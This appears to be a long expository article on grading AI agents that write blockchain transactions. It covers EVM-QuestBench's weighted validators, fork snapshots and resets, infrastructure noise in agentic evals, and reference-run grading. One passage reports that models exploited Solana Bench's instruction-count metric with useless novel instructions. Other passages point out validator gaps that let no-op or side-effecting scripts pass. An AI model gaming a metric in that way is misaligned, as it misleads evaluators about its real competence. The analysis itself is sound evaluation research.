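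Workflows take several rounds. The model first writes a plan. Then, in each round, it returns either one transaction or a query for data from the chain, such as a balance, and the runner sends back the result before the next round. The workflow ends when the model marks the task finished or runs out of rounds.

### Weights, tolerances and the cost of an extra round

The validator for a single action runs several yes-or-no checks and adds up the points for those that succeed:

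$$S_{\text{atomic}} = \sum_{c} w_c \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[f_c(s_{\text{pre}}, s_{\text{post}})\right]$$

Here $f_c$ is a check that compares the state before the transaction, $s_{\text{pre}}$, with the state after it, $s_{\text{post}}$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $w_c$ is the number of points for that check. The weights add up to 100, usually like this:

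| Check | Points | What the validator reads |
|---|---|---|
| The transaction succeeded | 30 | The receipt |
| It went to the right address | 20 | The transaction |
| It called the right function | 20 | The transaction |
| The state changed as requested | 30 | Balances or approvals before and after |

The formula is a little misleading, because only the last of these checks compares two states. The address and function checks concern how the script built its transaction. The calldata begins with a four-byte code derived from the function's signature (its name and argument types), so the validator can identify which function the script called without reading the script. For an ordinary token transfer, the signature is `transfer(address,uint256)` and the code is `0xa9059cbb`.

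The weights vary by task. When the script has to increase a counter in a contract, success alone is worth 40 points. Some tasks only ask for information, such as the number of the latest block, and don't change the chain's state. For these, the validator has to check the value the script returns, which makes it much closer to a unit test.

How much error a validator forgives depends on the kind of task:

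| Kind of task | Tolerance | What the validator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in BNB or tokens | 0.1% | Recipient, amount, change in balances |
| Approvals | None | Who may spend the tokens, and how many |
| Trades | 5% | Exchange contract, tokens traded through, amounts in and out |
| Adding liquidity | 5% | Amounts deposited, receipt tokens, state of the pool |
| Staking | "Small" | Which pool, staked balance, rewards |
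| Reading information | Numeric, unspecified | Returned value and its format |

Trades get the widest tolerance because the exchange rate depends on how much of each token is in the pool, and the trade itself changes those amounts. Approval amounts don't vary in this way because the script sets them directly.

A workflow gets no credit for partial progress. Its base score is 100 if the required final state holds and 0 if it doesn't. A model that makes the right trade and adds the liquidity but then stakes in the wrong pool gets nothing. The runner multiplies the base score by a factor for efficiency:

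$$S = S_{\text{base}} \times \min\left(1, \frac{K_{\text{opt}}}{K_{\text{act}}}\right)$$

$K_{\text{opt}}$ is the number of steps the task's writers consider optimal, and $K_{\text{act}}$ is the number of rounds the model used. A correct three-step workflow scores 100 if it takes three rounds or fewer, 75 if it takes four and 50 if it takes six.

Failed attempts and requests to read the chain both count as rounds. If the optimum doesn't already include a reading step, a model that checks the existing approval before it trades will score 75 on a three-step workflow, while one that skips the check and guesses correctly will score 100. Discouraging such checks seems strange for software that handles other people's money. Some tasks do allow for them. The longest workflow that Yang and colleagues describe has six optimal steps, starting with a query and ending with a verification.

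### Fifteen per cent or fifteen BNB

The percentage payment has its own version of the four checks. Suppose the account holds 96 BNB when the task begins, so that 15% is 14.4 BNB, and the script above runs. The validator then checks the following:

1. The receipt shows that the transaction succeeded (30 points).
2. The `to` field matches the recipient in the instruction (20 points).
3. The amount transferred is within 0.1% of 14.4 BNB (20 points).
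4. The sender's balance fell by 14.4 BNB plus the fee, and the recipient's rose by 14.4 BNB, again to within 0.1% (30 points).

The script gets 100 points. The validator calculated the expected amount, 14.4, from the balance on the fork, so nobody had to write it into the task beforehand.

Yang and colleagues report that some weaker models treat "15%" as 15 BNB. With 96 BNB in the account, the resulting script sends 4.2% too much. The transaction succeeds and reaches the right person, which earns 50 points, but it fails the amount check. It also fails the balance check, assuming this check uses the requested amount, not the amount sent.

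However, the runner funds the account with 100 BNB, and 15% of 100 BNB is 15 BNB. If the balance is still exactly 100 when the task begins, the misreading produces the correct payment, and no check on the final state could find anything wrong with it. Drawing a different percentage doesn't help. If the balance is $B$ and the instruction says $p$%, the script should send $pB/100$ but sends $p$, so the relative error is

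$$\frac{\left|p - pB/100\right|}{pB/100} = \frac{|100 - B|}{B}.$$

The percentage cancels out. Whether the validator notices depends only on the balance:

| Balance before the payment | 15% of it | Error from sending 15 BNB | Amount check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 BNB | 15 BNB | 0% | Passes |
| 99.95 BNB | 14.9925 BNB | 0.05% | Passes |
| 99.5 BNB | 14.925 BNB | 0.5% | Fails |
| 90 BNB | 13.5 BNB | 11.1% | Fails |

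With a tolerance of 0.1%, the validator catches this misreading only if the balance after set-up differs from 100 BNB by more than about 0.1 BNB. It may well differ by that much, because after funding the account, the runner supplies it with tokens and other assets and puts several contracts on the fork. If the account paid for any of this, its balance could easily have dropped far enough. If the runner provided everything from elsewhere, the balance could still be 100. Yang and colleagues don't state the balance after set-up. The runner restores the same snapshot before every task, so in a given run the validator would catch this misreading either every time or never.

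Funding the account with 137 BNB would let the validator distinguish a script that sends 15% of the balance from one that sends 15 BNB. A request for 15% would then require 20.55 BNB, so a script that sent 15 BNB would be 27% short. The validator would not need to change, because the errors it can detect depend on the starting state as much as on its checks.

The task of revoking an approval has a similar weakness. The script has to set another account's permission to spend a token to zero, but a new account hasn't given anybody that permission. Unless the set-up grants an approval first, the permission is already zero before the script runs, and a check that it is zero afterwards would pass even if the script did nothing. In that case, only the checks on the address and the function show whether the script tried to revoke anything.

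A starting state can also make a task impossible. One single-action task is to take out a flash loan, which the borrower has to repay within the same transaction. The task definition requires the account to approve the lending contract first. The approval and the loan take two transactions, but the runner accepts only one, so the set-up has to grant the approval in advance.

### Right result by the wrong route

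Checks on how the script built a transaction can help when the state shows little, but they can also penalize good solutions. The instruction for one task is "Burn {amount} {token_symbol} tokens", which means to destroy them. The validator checks for a transfer to the zero address, which nobody controls, yet the same definition lists `burn` among the functions that the token must have. A script that calls `burn` destroys the tokens as instructed but loses the 20 points for calling the right function. The pylint tests that required `get_annotation` were unfair in the same way, except that there a solution lost the whole score instead of part of it.

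Another task is to increase an existing approval by some amount. The definition lists calling `approve` instead of `increaseAllowance` as a common mistake, but a script can read the current approval, add the extra amount and call `approve` with the total, which leaves the same final state. `increaseAllowance` is safer on a live chain, where the other account might spend part of the old approval after the script reads it but before the new approval takes effect, and would then end up with more than the owner intended. On a private fork no other account is spending anything, so the state can't show the difference. Testing for the safer method would require a check on the function called, but then the instruction should specify that method. The task's wordings mention only a larger allowance.

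The address also matters in trades. In one of the paper's examples, "Swap 0.1 BNB to USDT" (USDT is a token designed to be worth one dollar), the validator expects the script to use a particular exchange, PancakeSwap. A script that got the same amount of USDT from a different exchange through a different function would lose 40 points under the usual weights and score 60.

A bad token transfer can still produce a receipt marked as a success. In one example, the token returns "false" and moves nothing. In another, Ben gets a trillionth of what he should. Both transfers use the right address and function and fail only the state check, so each scores 70. The usual weights therefore give more points to a payment that never arrived than to a trade that delivered the right tokens by an unexpected route.

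How much this matters depends on what counts as a pass. For summary statistics, Yang and colleagues set the threshold at 60 points, which both bad transfers would clear. Their leaderboard counts a script as passing only if every check succeeds. That excludes the bad transfers, but it also excludes the trade on the other exchange. Requiring only the state check would give the right verdict in all three cases, though it would be a poor rule for the revocation task if the permission starts at zero.

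None of these checks covers the frame condition, the requirement that nothing else changes. Yang and colleagues leave "richer security checks for transaction intent and side effects" to future work. Single-action tasks limit side effects by allowing only one transaction, and an excessive approval fails the approval tasks because they require the exact number of tokens. Workflows leave more room for side effects. If the validator checks only the result of the trade, a workflow that leaves an excessive approval in place gets full marks. A model could also send unrelated tokens to a stranger. If the required final state still held, it would lose points only for the extra round, scoring 75 instead of 100 on a three-step workflow.

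### What 20 models did

Yang and colleagues tested 20 models, mostly from 2025, in five rounds with new random values each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with an average of 8,236 out of a possible 10,700 points, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 7,863 and GPT-5 with 7,774. The weakest model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, averaged 145. The rankings were stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rounds, but some models with neighbouring ranks scored too closely to separate. For example, GPT-5's total varied from 7,241 to 8,121, a range that includes Gemini 3 Pro's average.

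The division between single actions and workflows is more interesting than the totals:

| Model | Single actions (of 6,200) | Workflows (of 4,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4,278 | 3,958 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4,302 | 3,561 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3,265 | 3,768 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3,071 | 3,638 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3,221 | 2,367 |
| Devstral-2512 | 2,892 | 21 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 69% of the available points for single actions and 88% for workflows, even though workflows should be harder. This is probably because a model gets one try at a single action and no feedback, while in a workflow it can read the chain, see an error and try again. Yang and colleagues describe models like DeepSeek-V3.2 as stronger at sequencing than at precision. That may be right, but these scores can't separate skill at sequencing from the benefit of retrying.

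The lowest scores in the workflow ranking mostly reflect trouble with the interface. Devstral-2512 and two of the Qwen coding models kept returning modules that had the wrong structure or lacked a required library. A developer using these models would need to know that, but it isn't evidence about whether they understand blockchain transactions.

A model's points include partial credit for attempts that don't pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 35 single-action tasks on average, which accounts for at most 3,500 of its 4,278 points, so at least 778 came from partial credit. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, partial credit made up at least 1,065 of 3,265 points, or about a third. Partial credit can also change how models rank. GPT-5.1 scored more points than Kimi-K2-Thinking on single actions (3,715 to 3,605), but Kimi passed slightly more tasks (29.2 to 28.0).

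The pass counts for workflows don't fit the leaderboard's definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 is listed with 13 passes, worth at most 1,300 points, yet it scored 2,367. A workflow earns points only if its final state is right, so Haiku must have reached the right state in almost 24 of the 45 workflows on average, and probably in more. The count makes sense if the 60-point threshold for workflows applies after the deduction for extra rounds, because a three-step workflow drops below 60 once it takes six rounds. Haiku averaged 5.9 rounds per workflow, compared with an average optimum of 3.3.

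Much of the models' shortfall on workflows seems to come from taking extra rounds, though Yang and colleagues take Haiku's 13 passes as confirmation that completing workflows requires more than precision in single actions. The best models may even have completed every workflow. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average workflow score is within a tenth of a point of the reported step efficiency. If that efficiency is averaged over all 45 workflows, these models lost points only for taking extra rounds.

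### Do the tolerances matter?

Any tolerance is somewhat arbitrary, and a different choice might have changed the ranking. Yang and colleagues tested this by re-scoring all 10,700 attempts with tolerances from half to three times the original size. Every model's score stayed exactly the same. The distribution of outcomes explains why:

| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some points, no deviation from the expected value | 7,013 | 65.5% |
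| Some points, tiny deviation from rounding | 72 | 0.7% |
| No points, script failed to run or had the wrong format | 1,931 | 18.0% |
| No points, transaction reverted | 493 | 4.6% |
| No points, other failure | 1,191 | 11.1% |

The 72 deviations were all around 10⁻¹¹ per cent. No attempt that scored points was off by, say, 0.2% or 4%, so a tighter or looser tolerance would not have reclassified anything. Even trades can be this exact, because nobody else uses the fork and the exchange rate doesn't move while the script is running. A future model that found a slightly worse route for a trade could still benefit from the 5% tolerance.

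Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the models' outputs were "either exactly correct or catastrophically wrong" holds for the amounts but not for the attempts as a whole. The leaderboard passes total about 4,380 over the five rounds, while 7,085 attempts scored points. About 2,700 attempts therefore scored points without passing, either because a single action failed one of its checks or because a workflow took too many rounds. Their scores depend heavily on the weights and the step rule, and re-scoring them with different weights would have been a harder test of the benchmark than changing the tolerances.

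The distribution is also hard to reconcile with the story about 15 BNB. If the validator caught that misreading, the attempt should have kept 50 points and shown a deviation of more than 0.1%, but no scoring attempt fits that description. Perhaps the misreadings occurred outside these five rounds, or got no points for some other reason. The account may also have actually held 100 BNB, so that the misreadings counted as exact matches, but the paper describes the validator detecting the error, which is evidence against this explanation. The records of individual attempts would settle the question, but Yang and colleagues haven't released them.

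### Counting instructions instead

Some ways of scoring code that acts on a blockchain take less work than writing a validator for every task. The Solana Foundation's *Introducing Solana Bench* (2025) describes one for Solana, a blockchain with a different design from Ethereum's. The foundation had tried question-and-answer benchmarks, which cost too much to maintain, and tests of how models call particular tools, which broke too easily. Solana Bench instead counts the new *instructions* that a model executes successfully, and it has no list of tasks with right answers. Each instruction calls a program on the chain, and a Solana transaction consists of one or more instructions.

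The benchmark has two versions. Basic gives the model only the standard programming libraries for Solana, and Swap adds libraries for several exchanges and some example prompts. Both reward a model for building valid transactions, recovering from errors and trying many different programs. The foundation calls this "operational competence" and says the benchmark doesn't measure profit and loss.

For that purpose the count is reasonable, and it needs no tolerances, weights or expected amounts. But a model can raise it by executing instructions that are new to the count and achieve nothing useful. Colosseum, an investor in Solana start-ups, reports in its newsletter that models exploited the metric. The result also isn't compared with a request, so a payment to Carol that should have gone to Ben adds as much to the count as the correct payment would have. EVM-QuestBench's validator would take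 points off for the wrong recipient, because it checks the recipient against the one named in the instruction.

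## Giving every attempt the same starting state

A change in the final state is evidence about a script only if the script caused it. Unit tests of a function like `sort_list` rarely have trouble with this, because the result depends on the list the grader passes in, not on which tests ran earlier. A validator reads data that remains after the script ends, so anything one attempt leaves behind becomes part of the next attempt's starting state.

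Suppose Ana has 100 tokens and hasn't let anybody else take them. The first task is to allow an exchange to take up to 50. The second is to trade 20 tokens for BNB on that exchange. A correct script for the second task approves the exchange and then trades, but the model writes one that goes straight to the trade. Its verdict depends on whether the runner reset the fork after the first task:

| Before the second task | The exchange may take | The faulty script's trade | Verdict |
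|---|---|---|---|
| The runner resets the fork | 0 tokens | Reverts | Fail |
| The runner does nothing | 50 tokens | Goes through | Pass (false positive) |

A better validator for the second task wouldn't fix this, because the trade did take place. Leftover state can also make a correct script fail, as when a third task is to trade 90 tokens but Ana has only 80 left after the second. The verdicts therefore depend on the order of the tasks and on how the model did on earlier ones. If the model had failed the first task, its second script would have failed too, because there would have been no approval in place.

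### How a fork gets its data

Many blockchain developers make forks with Anvil, part of the Foundry toolkit. Anvil is a *node*, a program that stores chain data, runs transactions and answers queries, but it runs privately on one machine. To start a fork, the user supplies the address of a remote node on the real network and, optionally, a block number. A *block* is a batch of transactions, and the state at a given block is the state after that batch and all earlier ones have run.

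Anvil doesn't copy the whole state in advance. It fetches values when a transaction needs them, using a component whose source code is on the documentation site docs.rs. If Ana pays Ben 20 tokens, this happens:

1. Anvil starts to run the token's transfer function, for which it needs the contract's code and Ana's balance. Contracts keep such data in numbered storage slots.
2. It looks for each value in a local cache.
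3. If a value isn't there, it requests it from the remote node as of the chosen block and adds the answer to the cache.
4. The transfer changes both balances. Anvil stores the new values locally and never sends them to the real chain.
5. Any later query about Ana's balance gets the local value.

A fork therefore downloads only the small part of the chain that the scripts touch, but the remote node must still have the old values. Many nodes keep only recent state, and only an *archive node* keeps all of it. The source code includes a warning for people who try to fork from an older block without an archive node.

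### What a revert undoes

After the runner funds the account and finishes the rest of the set-up, it saves a snapshot. According to Foundry's *RPC method reference*, `anvil_snapshot` saves the chain's state at the current block and returns an ID, and `anvil_revert` restores that state. The revert discards every later transaction along with its effects on balances, approvals and other contract data.

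Each revert also uses up its snapshot, so the runner has to take a new one every time:

```python
start = snapshot()
for task in tasks:
    run_and_grade(task)
    revert(start)
    start = snapshot()
```

The Python library web3-ethereum-defi has a helper, `reset_anvil_snapshot`, that performs the last two steps together. Without the last line, the second revert would fail, and a runner that doesn't check for the failure might continue. The library's `evm_snapshot_revert` helper has a `strict` setting that turns this failure into a test error, but it is off by default. A benchmark should stop as soon as a revert fails, because every later verdict is suspect.

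The snapshot covers only the chain. Files that a script writes to disk remain there for the next script to read, and the runner's own memory also survives. The chain numbers each account's transactions in order, and some programs keep their own count. If an attempt brings that count to 8 and the revert takes the chain back to 5, the next transaction's number is three too high, and it stays pending because the three before it are missing. Similarly, when a testing library replaces contracts with fakes, a contract created after the revert may get the same address as a discarded one, and the library then applies the old fake answers to it. The download cache survives too, but this is harmless as long as the block stays the same, since the cache holds values from the real chain.

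There are two other ways to reset a fork, which Viem's *Snapshot and Restore* guide compares with snapshots:

| Method | What the runner gets back | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot and revert | The fork as it was after set-up | Works only within one running Anvil process |
| Save the state to a file and load it | The saved state | Loading merges the file into the current chain, so an approval that isn't in the file may survive |
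| Reset the fork to a block | The real chain at that block | The runner has to repeat the set-up |

Loading the file into a newly started Anvil avoids the merging problem. The third method can also go wrong, because calling `anvil_reset` without naming a fork produces an empty chain.

With any method, the code being graded must not be able to reach the grader or its evidence, which is one reason Yang and colleagues hide the signing key from the model. Anvil's ten default accounts would be a poor choice for a hidden key because they are publicly known, as Foundry's *Anvil* page warns.

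### Databases, desktops and shells

The database reset that takes the least work is a *rollback*. The runner opens a transaction (a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all), runs the script inside it, checks the result and cancels the whole group. This doesn't work if the script makes its changes permanent itself or opens its own connection to the database. Even a successful rollback can leave traces. For example, the database program PostgreSQL doesn't reset the counters that number new records. If the runner rolls back payment number 7, the next payment becomes number 8, and a validator that checks for number 7 will fail a correct script.

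Pysklo and colleagues give each run its own *schema*, a named set of tables inside a PostgreSQL database, so many runs can take place at once without affecting each other's data. They fill the tables from a template so that every run of a task starts with identical records. The agent's code runs in a container, and the system redirects its network traffic to copies of the workplace services, which use that run's tables.

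Yang and colleagues call their resets "snapshot isolation", but in database theory this term means a guarantee for transactions that run at the same time. Each transaction reads the data as they stood when it began, and if two try to change the same record, only the first to finish succeeds. The guarantee doesn't restore an earlier state after a transaction has finished, so a database with snapshot isolation in this sense would still have carried Ana's leftover approval into the second task.

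For command-line tasks, the usual method is to start a new container for each attempt from a fixed *image* (a saved collection of files and programs) and delete the container afterwards. Desktop tasks can also need programs to be already running, such as a spreadsheet open with unsaved changes. A virtual-machine snapshot can restore these because it can store the machine's memory as well as its disk. OSWorld uses virtual-machine snapshots for its resets.

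A local reset can't undo an email sent to a real address or stop the outside world from changing. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used fixed container images, but its tasks could access the internet. The notes for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) list nine of the 89 tasks as affected by changes outside the container since the benchmark's release.

Some starting states are also hard to create. In *StatePortal*, Peng, Tao and colleagues (2026) study software in which the interesting action comes only after a long series of steps, as in many games. Their system has a language model read the program's source code and write a *checkpoint*, a file that restores the desired state directly. Agents that began at the first screen reached the task's starting state in 7.8% of trials and completed no tasks. The same agents completed 10.4% of tasks when they began from checkpoints. Without checkpoints, the benchmark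 would mostly have measured whether agents could reach the start of the task.

The checkpoints often failed, and only 36.6% of those trials began in a valid starting state. A benchmark's builders could discard the bad checkpoints in advance, though, and the good ones replay reliably. Peng and colleagues replayed 112 checkpoints a total of 1,361 times, and 98.9% of the replays gave the original verdict. No model made any decisions during the replays, so the other 15 verdicts changed because of the software or the grader.

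A restored state can also contain the right data and still look wrong on screen. To test for this, Peng and colleagues made 80 screenshots that were blank or partly covered, while the stored data stayed correct. Checks on the data passed all 80, but a vision model rejected 77. These faults are crude, so the model may miss more of the subtle ones. It also rejected about 5% of acceptable screenshots, so adding a visual check to a grader creates some false negatives.

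### A fixed block or the latest one

When forking a blockchain, the runner can *pin* the fork to a chosen block or use the newest one. The documentation recommends pinning. *Forking a network*, from Hardhat, another Ethereum toolkit, warns that tests without pinning are less deterministic, because the remote state can change between runs, and slower, because the runner can't reuse the cache when the block is new.

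EVM-QuestBench forks at the latest block for every run. All tasks within a run share the same block, but separate runs can differ in market conditions as well as in the models' answers. Suppose one BNB buys 600 USDT in March and 660 in June. A script that trades 0.1 BNB and requires at least 62 USDT in return will revert on a March fork and succeed on a June one. If two models write this script, and their developers test one in March and the other in June, only the model tested in June passes.

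Pinning removes these differences, but the fork gradually goes out of date. An exchange that opened after the pinned block doesn't exist on the fork, so a script that uses it fails even though it would work on the real chain. A script that uses an exchange everyone has since abandoned still passes. Testing whether a model can handle today's chain is a good reason to use the latest block. The comparison is still fair if every model runs on the same block, and if the testers publish the block's number, anyone with an archive node can recreate the fork later.

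A benchmark can also change its pinned block from time to time, as long as nobody compares scores from before and after. The notes for Terminal-Bench 4.0 have a sensible rule for benchmark changes. A change to what the agent encounters, including the data, means running all the models again, so a new block would require new runs. A change to the grader means only regrading the old attempts, and a change to the documentation leaves the scores as they are.

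Pinning the newest block is risky because the network may still replace it. The Python tool Titanoboa comes with a warning that caching a fresh block can lead to incorrect results. To reduce this risk, Foundry by default requests data using the block's hash, an identifier calculated from its contents, instead of its number. Foundry's *Fork Testing* guide notes that this protection is weaker if the remote node accepts only numbers. For a cache that several programs share, the guide recommends pinning to a finalized block, which the network will no longer replace.

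### Clocks, prices and failed requests

Some things a script can depend on still vary when the block is pinned. According to Foundry's settings reference, a fork in Forge, Foundry's tool for testing contracts, uses the remote node's current price for transaction fees unless the user sets one. A contract that uses this price could behave differently on two days even at the same block.

Time is a more common source of trouble. Trades on an exchange usually have a deadline, after which they revert. Suppose a script reads the computer's clock and sets a deadline 20 minutes ahead, but the runner has moved the fork's clock forward by 30 days to let staking rewards build up. On the fork, the deadline passed weeks ago, so a correct trade reverts. If the fork's clock is a month behind, a script that mistakenly sets its deadline an hour in the past will pass. Anvil lets the runner set the time of the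 next block, and the runner should set the same time every time it restores the starting state. The task should also tell the model to read the time from the chain.

Moving the clock can also make prices unusable. Some lending contracts read their prices from another contract, which outside companies keep up to date, and reject any price older than a set limit, such as an hour. Nobody updates prices on a private fork, so after the runner moves the clock forward by a day, these lending contracts will reject every loan, even if the script is correct.

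Finally, the remote node can fail during an attempt. Providers limit how many requests a user can make. Anvil retries failed requests, but the default number of retries isn't always enough, so Foundry's *Forking* page offers settings to change it. If a request still fails after the last retry, the script gets an error that its own code didn't cause. The runner should record this as an infrastructure error and repeat the attempt, not count it as a fail.

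On a pinned fork, these failures are more likely for the first model to use a contract than for later models, because values already in the cache need no request. Running the reference solutions before any model would cache most of the necessary values.

### When the copy behaves differently

A fork copies the chain's data, but the local program supplies the rules for running transactions, and those rules can differ from the real chain's. pcaversaccio (2023) demonstrates this problem in *fork-testing-evm-compatibility* with a fork of Optimism, an Ethereum-compatible chain. Ethereum had recently added an instruction called PUSH0, and chains like Optimism adopted such changes on their own schedules. A local fork that follows Ethereum's newer rules will run a contract containing PUSH0 even if the real chain would reject it. According to Foundry's current documentation, Anvil infers the type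 of network from the chain it forks and lets users choose a version of the rules. This should make the mistake less likely.

The set-up can also create a state that the real chain could never reach. Foundry's tools can give an account tokens by writing a new balance directly into the token contract's storage. In Forge, this leaves the token's recorded total supply unchanged unless the user asks Forge to adjust it, so the balances can add up to more than the supply. This wouldn't affect most scripts, but a correct script that calculates Ana's share of all tokens would get a wrong answer.

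Services such as the messaging platform Slack can't be forked, because their code and data are private. For Agent-Diff, Pysklo and colleagues wrote replicas of Slack, Google Calendar, the file-storage service Box and the project tracker Linear, based on public documentation. They treat a service as a function $f$ that takes a request $r$ and a state $S$ and produces a new state and a reply. The replica $\hat{f}$ is good enough if

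$$f(r, S) = \hat{f}(r, S) \quad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R}^* \text{ and every } S,$$

where $\mathcal{R}^*$ is the set of requests that the benchmark's tasks involve. The replica doesn't have to reproduce the rest of the service, which makes the job feasible. But an agent may find a valid solution that uses a request outside $\mathcal{R}^*$. If the replica doesn't support that request, the agent could fail a task that it would have completed on the real service.

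To check a replica, its builders run *conformance tests*, which send the same request to the real service and the replica and compare the replies. For example, if the real service doesn't allow two channels with the same name, a test would try to create both channels on each system and check that each refuses the second. Pysklo and colleagues ran such tests automatically and looked for unusual cases that might expose a difference. The formula covers every possible state, but tests can only try some of them. The tests also need repeating because the real service may change after the benchmark's release.

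### How much the infrastructure moves scores

Two attempts can start from identical data and still face different conditions if one machine has more memory than the other. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured the effect of such differences on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that lists recommended memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first noticed that its scores didn't match the public leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors.

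The cause was the way its system enforced the recommendations. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit, and the system kills the container if it goes over the limit. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so even a brief spike was fatal. The leaderboard's provider allowed temporary excesses. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with six different resource settings, including these three:

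| Hard limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. When the limit was removed altogether, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4, so preventing crashes can't explain the whole increase. With more memory, the agent could also use methods that had been impossible before. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other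 AI models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

A memory limit is therefore part of the task, and benchmark designers have to choose one. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the hard limit separately, with a gap large enough to absorb spikes but too small to raise scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used this method to set its limits and gives every task eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never use up. For version 2.1, the maintainers had already found eight tasks with too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably.

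The effect is smaller when tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each and found that five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It also saw scores vary with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it didn't measure this. It advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the developers have documented and matched their set-ups.

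Scores still vary from run to run when the set-ups match. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even when they set the models to choose the most likely word every time. If two equally good models each get a single run, and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a 2-point gap would be unremarkable.

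Infrastructure can also affect which tasks are scored. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solves 70% of 477 problems could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how it would have done on the missing 23.

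## Using a reference run to define the right final state

If a runner can give every attempt the same starting state, it can also run the reference solution from that state and use the result as the expected answer. Nobody has to work out in advance how much USDT a trade of 0.1 BNB should bring in, because the reference solution makes the trade on a copy of the same fork, at the same exchange rate, and the grader compares the two outcomes. A script that trades on a different exchange can still pass if it gets nearly the same amount, whereas EVM-QuestBench's hand-written checks would take 40 points off its score.

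Write $\Delta(p, s_0)$ for the state difference that a program $p$ produces from the starting state $s_0$. An attempt $a$ passes if its state difference matches that of the reference $r$:

$$\Delta(a, s_0) \approx \Delta(r, s_0).$$

The benchmark's builders no longer have to write checks for every task, but they need a good reference run, a starting state in which mistakes show up, and a rule for which differences to ignore.

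### Real transactions as references

*INTENT2TX* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses real Ethereum transactions as its references. Pan and colleagues began with more than a million transaction calls from 300 days between March 2025 and January 2026. They kept successful calls to contracts with published source code, which let them decode the raw bytes into function names and values, and ended up with 29,921 single transactions. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to turn each transaction into a request that a user might have typed, and spot-checked these requests by hand. They built another 1,575 tasks by joining transactions that the same account had sent in quick succession.

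The model under test gets the request and a list of well-known addresses. It returns the contract, the function, the parameters and the amount of ether to send. In a second setting, it also sees three similar requests with their transactions.

The strictest text score requires the reference's contract address and function, and every parameter must have the same name, type and value. (Pan and colleagues call this score pass@1, although it doesn't involve running anything.) For single transactions, they also run the model's answer and the reference on forks of Ethereum taken one block before the original transaction. *Executability* is the share of the model's transactions that succeed. *State agreement* is the share that also change the accounts in the same way as the reference, to within 1%. Claude Opus 4.5 got these results:

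| | Text match | Executability | State agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 0.01 | 0.513 | 0.472 |
| With three examples | 0.41 | 0.729 | 0.706 |

The text match is so low partly because the requests leave out details needed for an exact match. One multi-step task includes sending 15,107,747.49 units of a token called SPELL, but the original sender's amount had 18 decimal places, so even a model that follows the request exactly fails the text match. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped the fraction and sent 15,107,747, which is about 0.000003% too little and would be well within the 1% rule.

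However, the columns cover different sets of requests, because the execution figures include only those whose reference transaction ran successfully on the fork. Pan and colleagues don't report how many did. Without examples, this difference could explain the gap between 0.01 and 0.472 only if no more than a few per cent of the references ran. With examples, it could explain the whole gap. If 58% of the references ran and all the text matches were among them, the text match on those requests would also be about 0.71.

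A reference can fail because of the block chosen for the fork. Transactions within a block run in order, and each sees the changes made by earlier ones. The Ethereum Foundation has a test for this rule. Suppose Ana received 20 tokens and sent them to Ben within the same block. On a fork from one block earlier, she doesn't have the tokens yet, so her real transaction reverts. Running the block's earlier transactions first would fix this.

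The model's transaction can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether the model understood the request. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to trade ether for a token but doesn't mention a deadline. The real transaction's deadline was 28 November 2025, but Claude Haiku 4.5 made up one of 17 March 2025. On a fork from late November, its trade would revert.

The improvement with examples should also be treated with some caution. Pan and colleagues choose the examples mainly by overlap in contract and function, but a new request doesn't come with either. If they took the contract and function from the reference transaction, the examples revealed part of the answer.

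### Approvals and votes

Of the Claude Opus 4.5 transactions that ran, 92% agreed with the reference when the model was given no examples, and 97% did when it was given them. How much this agreement means depends on what the grader compares. Approvals move no tokens and votes change only a tally, so for these requests, comparing balances adds nothing to checking that the transaction runs. If the request is to vote yes and the model votes no, both its transaction and the reference succeed, and the resulting balances match. An approval for the wrong exchange, or for a thousand times too many tokens, also passes.

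Pan and colleagues define state agreement by "account-level state changes" and give token balances as their only example. They don't mention approvals or votes there, although the dataset has a governance category and they describe workflows that begin with an approval. It is therefore unclear whether the 0.706 includes transactions whose effects the grader never checked.

Approvals would be easy to add. The documentation for Range's transaction simulator lists them as a separate output from balance changes and transfers. Votes take more work because each voting contract stores them differently. The grader could instead compare all the contract data that changed, but then it would fail a correct trade made on a different exchange, because that trade changes different contracts.

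The 1% tolerance is also generous for plain payments. If the request is to send 1,000 USDT, a transfer of 991 USDT passes. The tolerance in EVM-QuestBench is a tenth as large.

### When only one database will do

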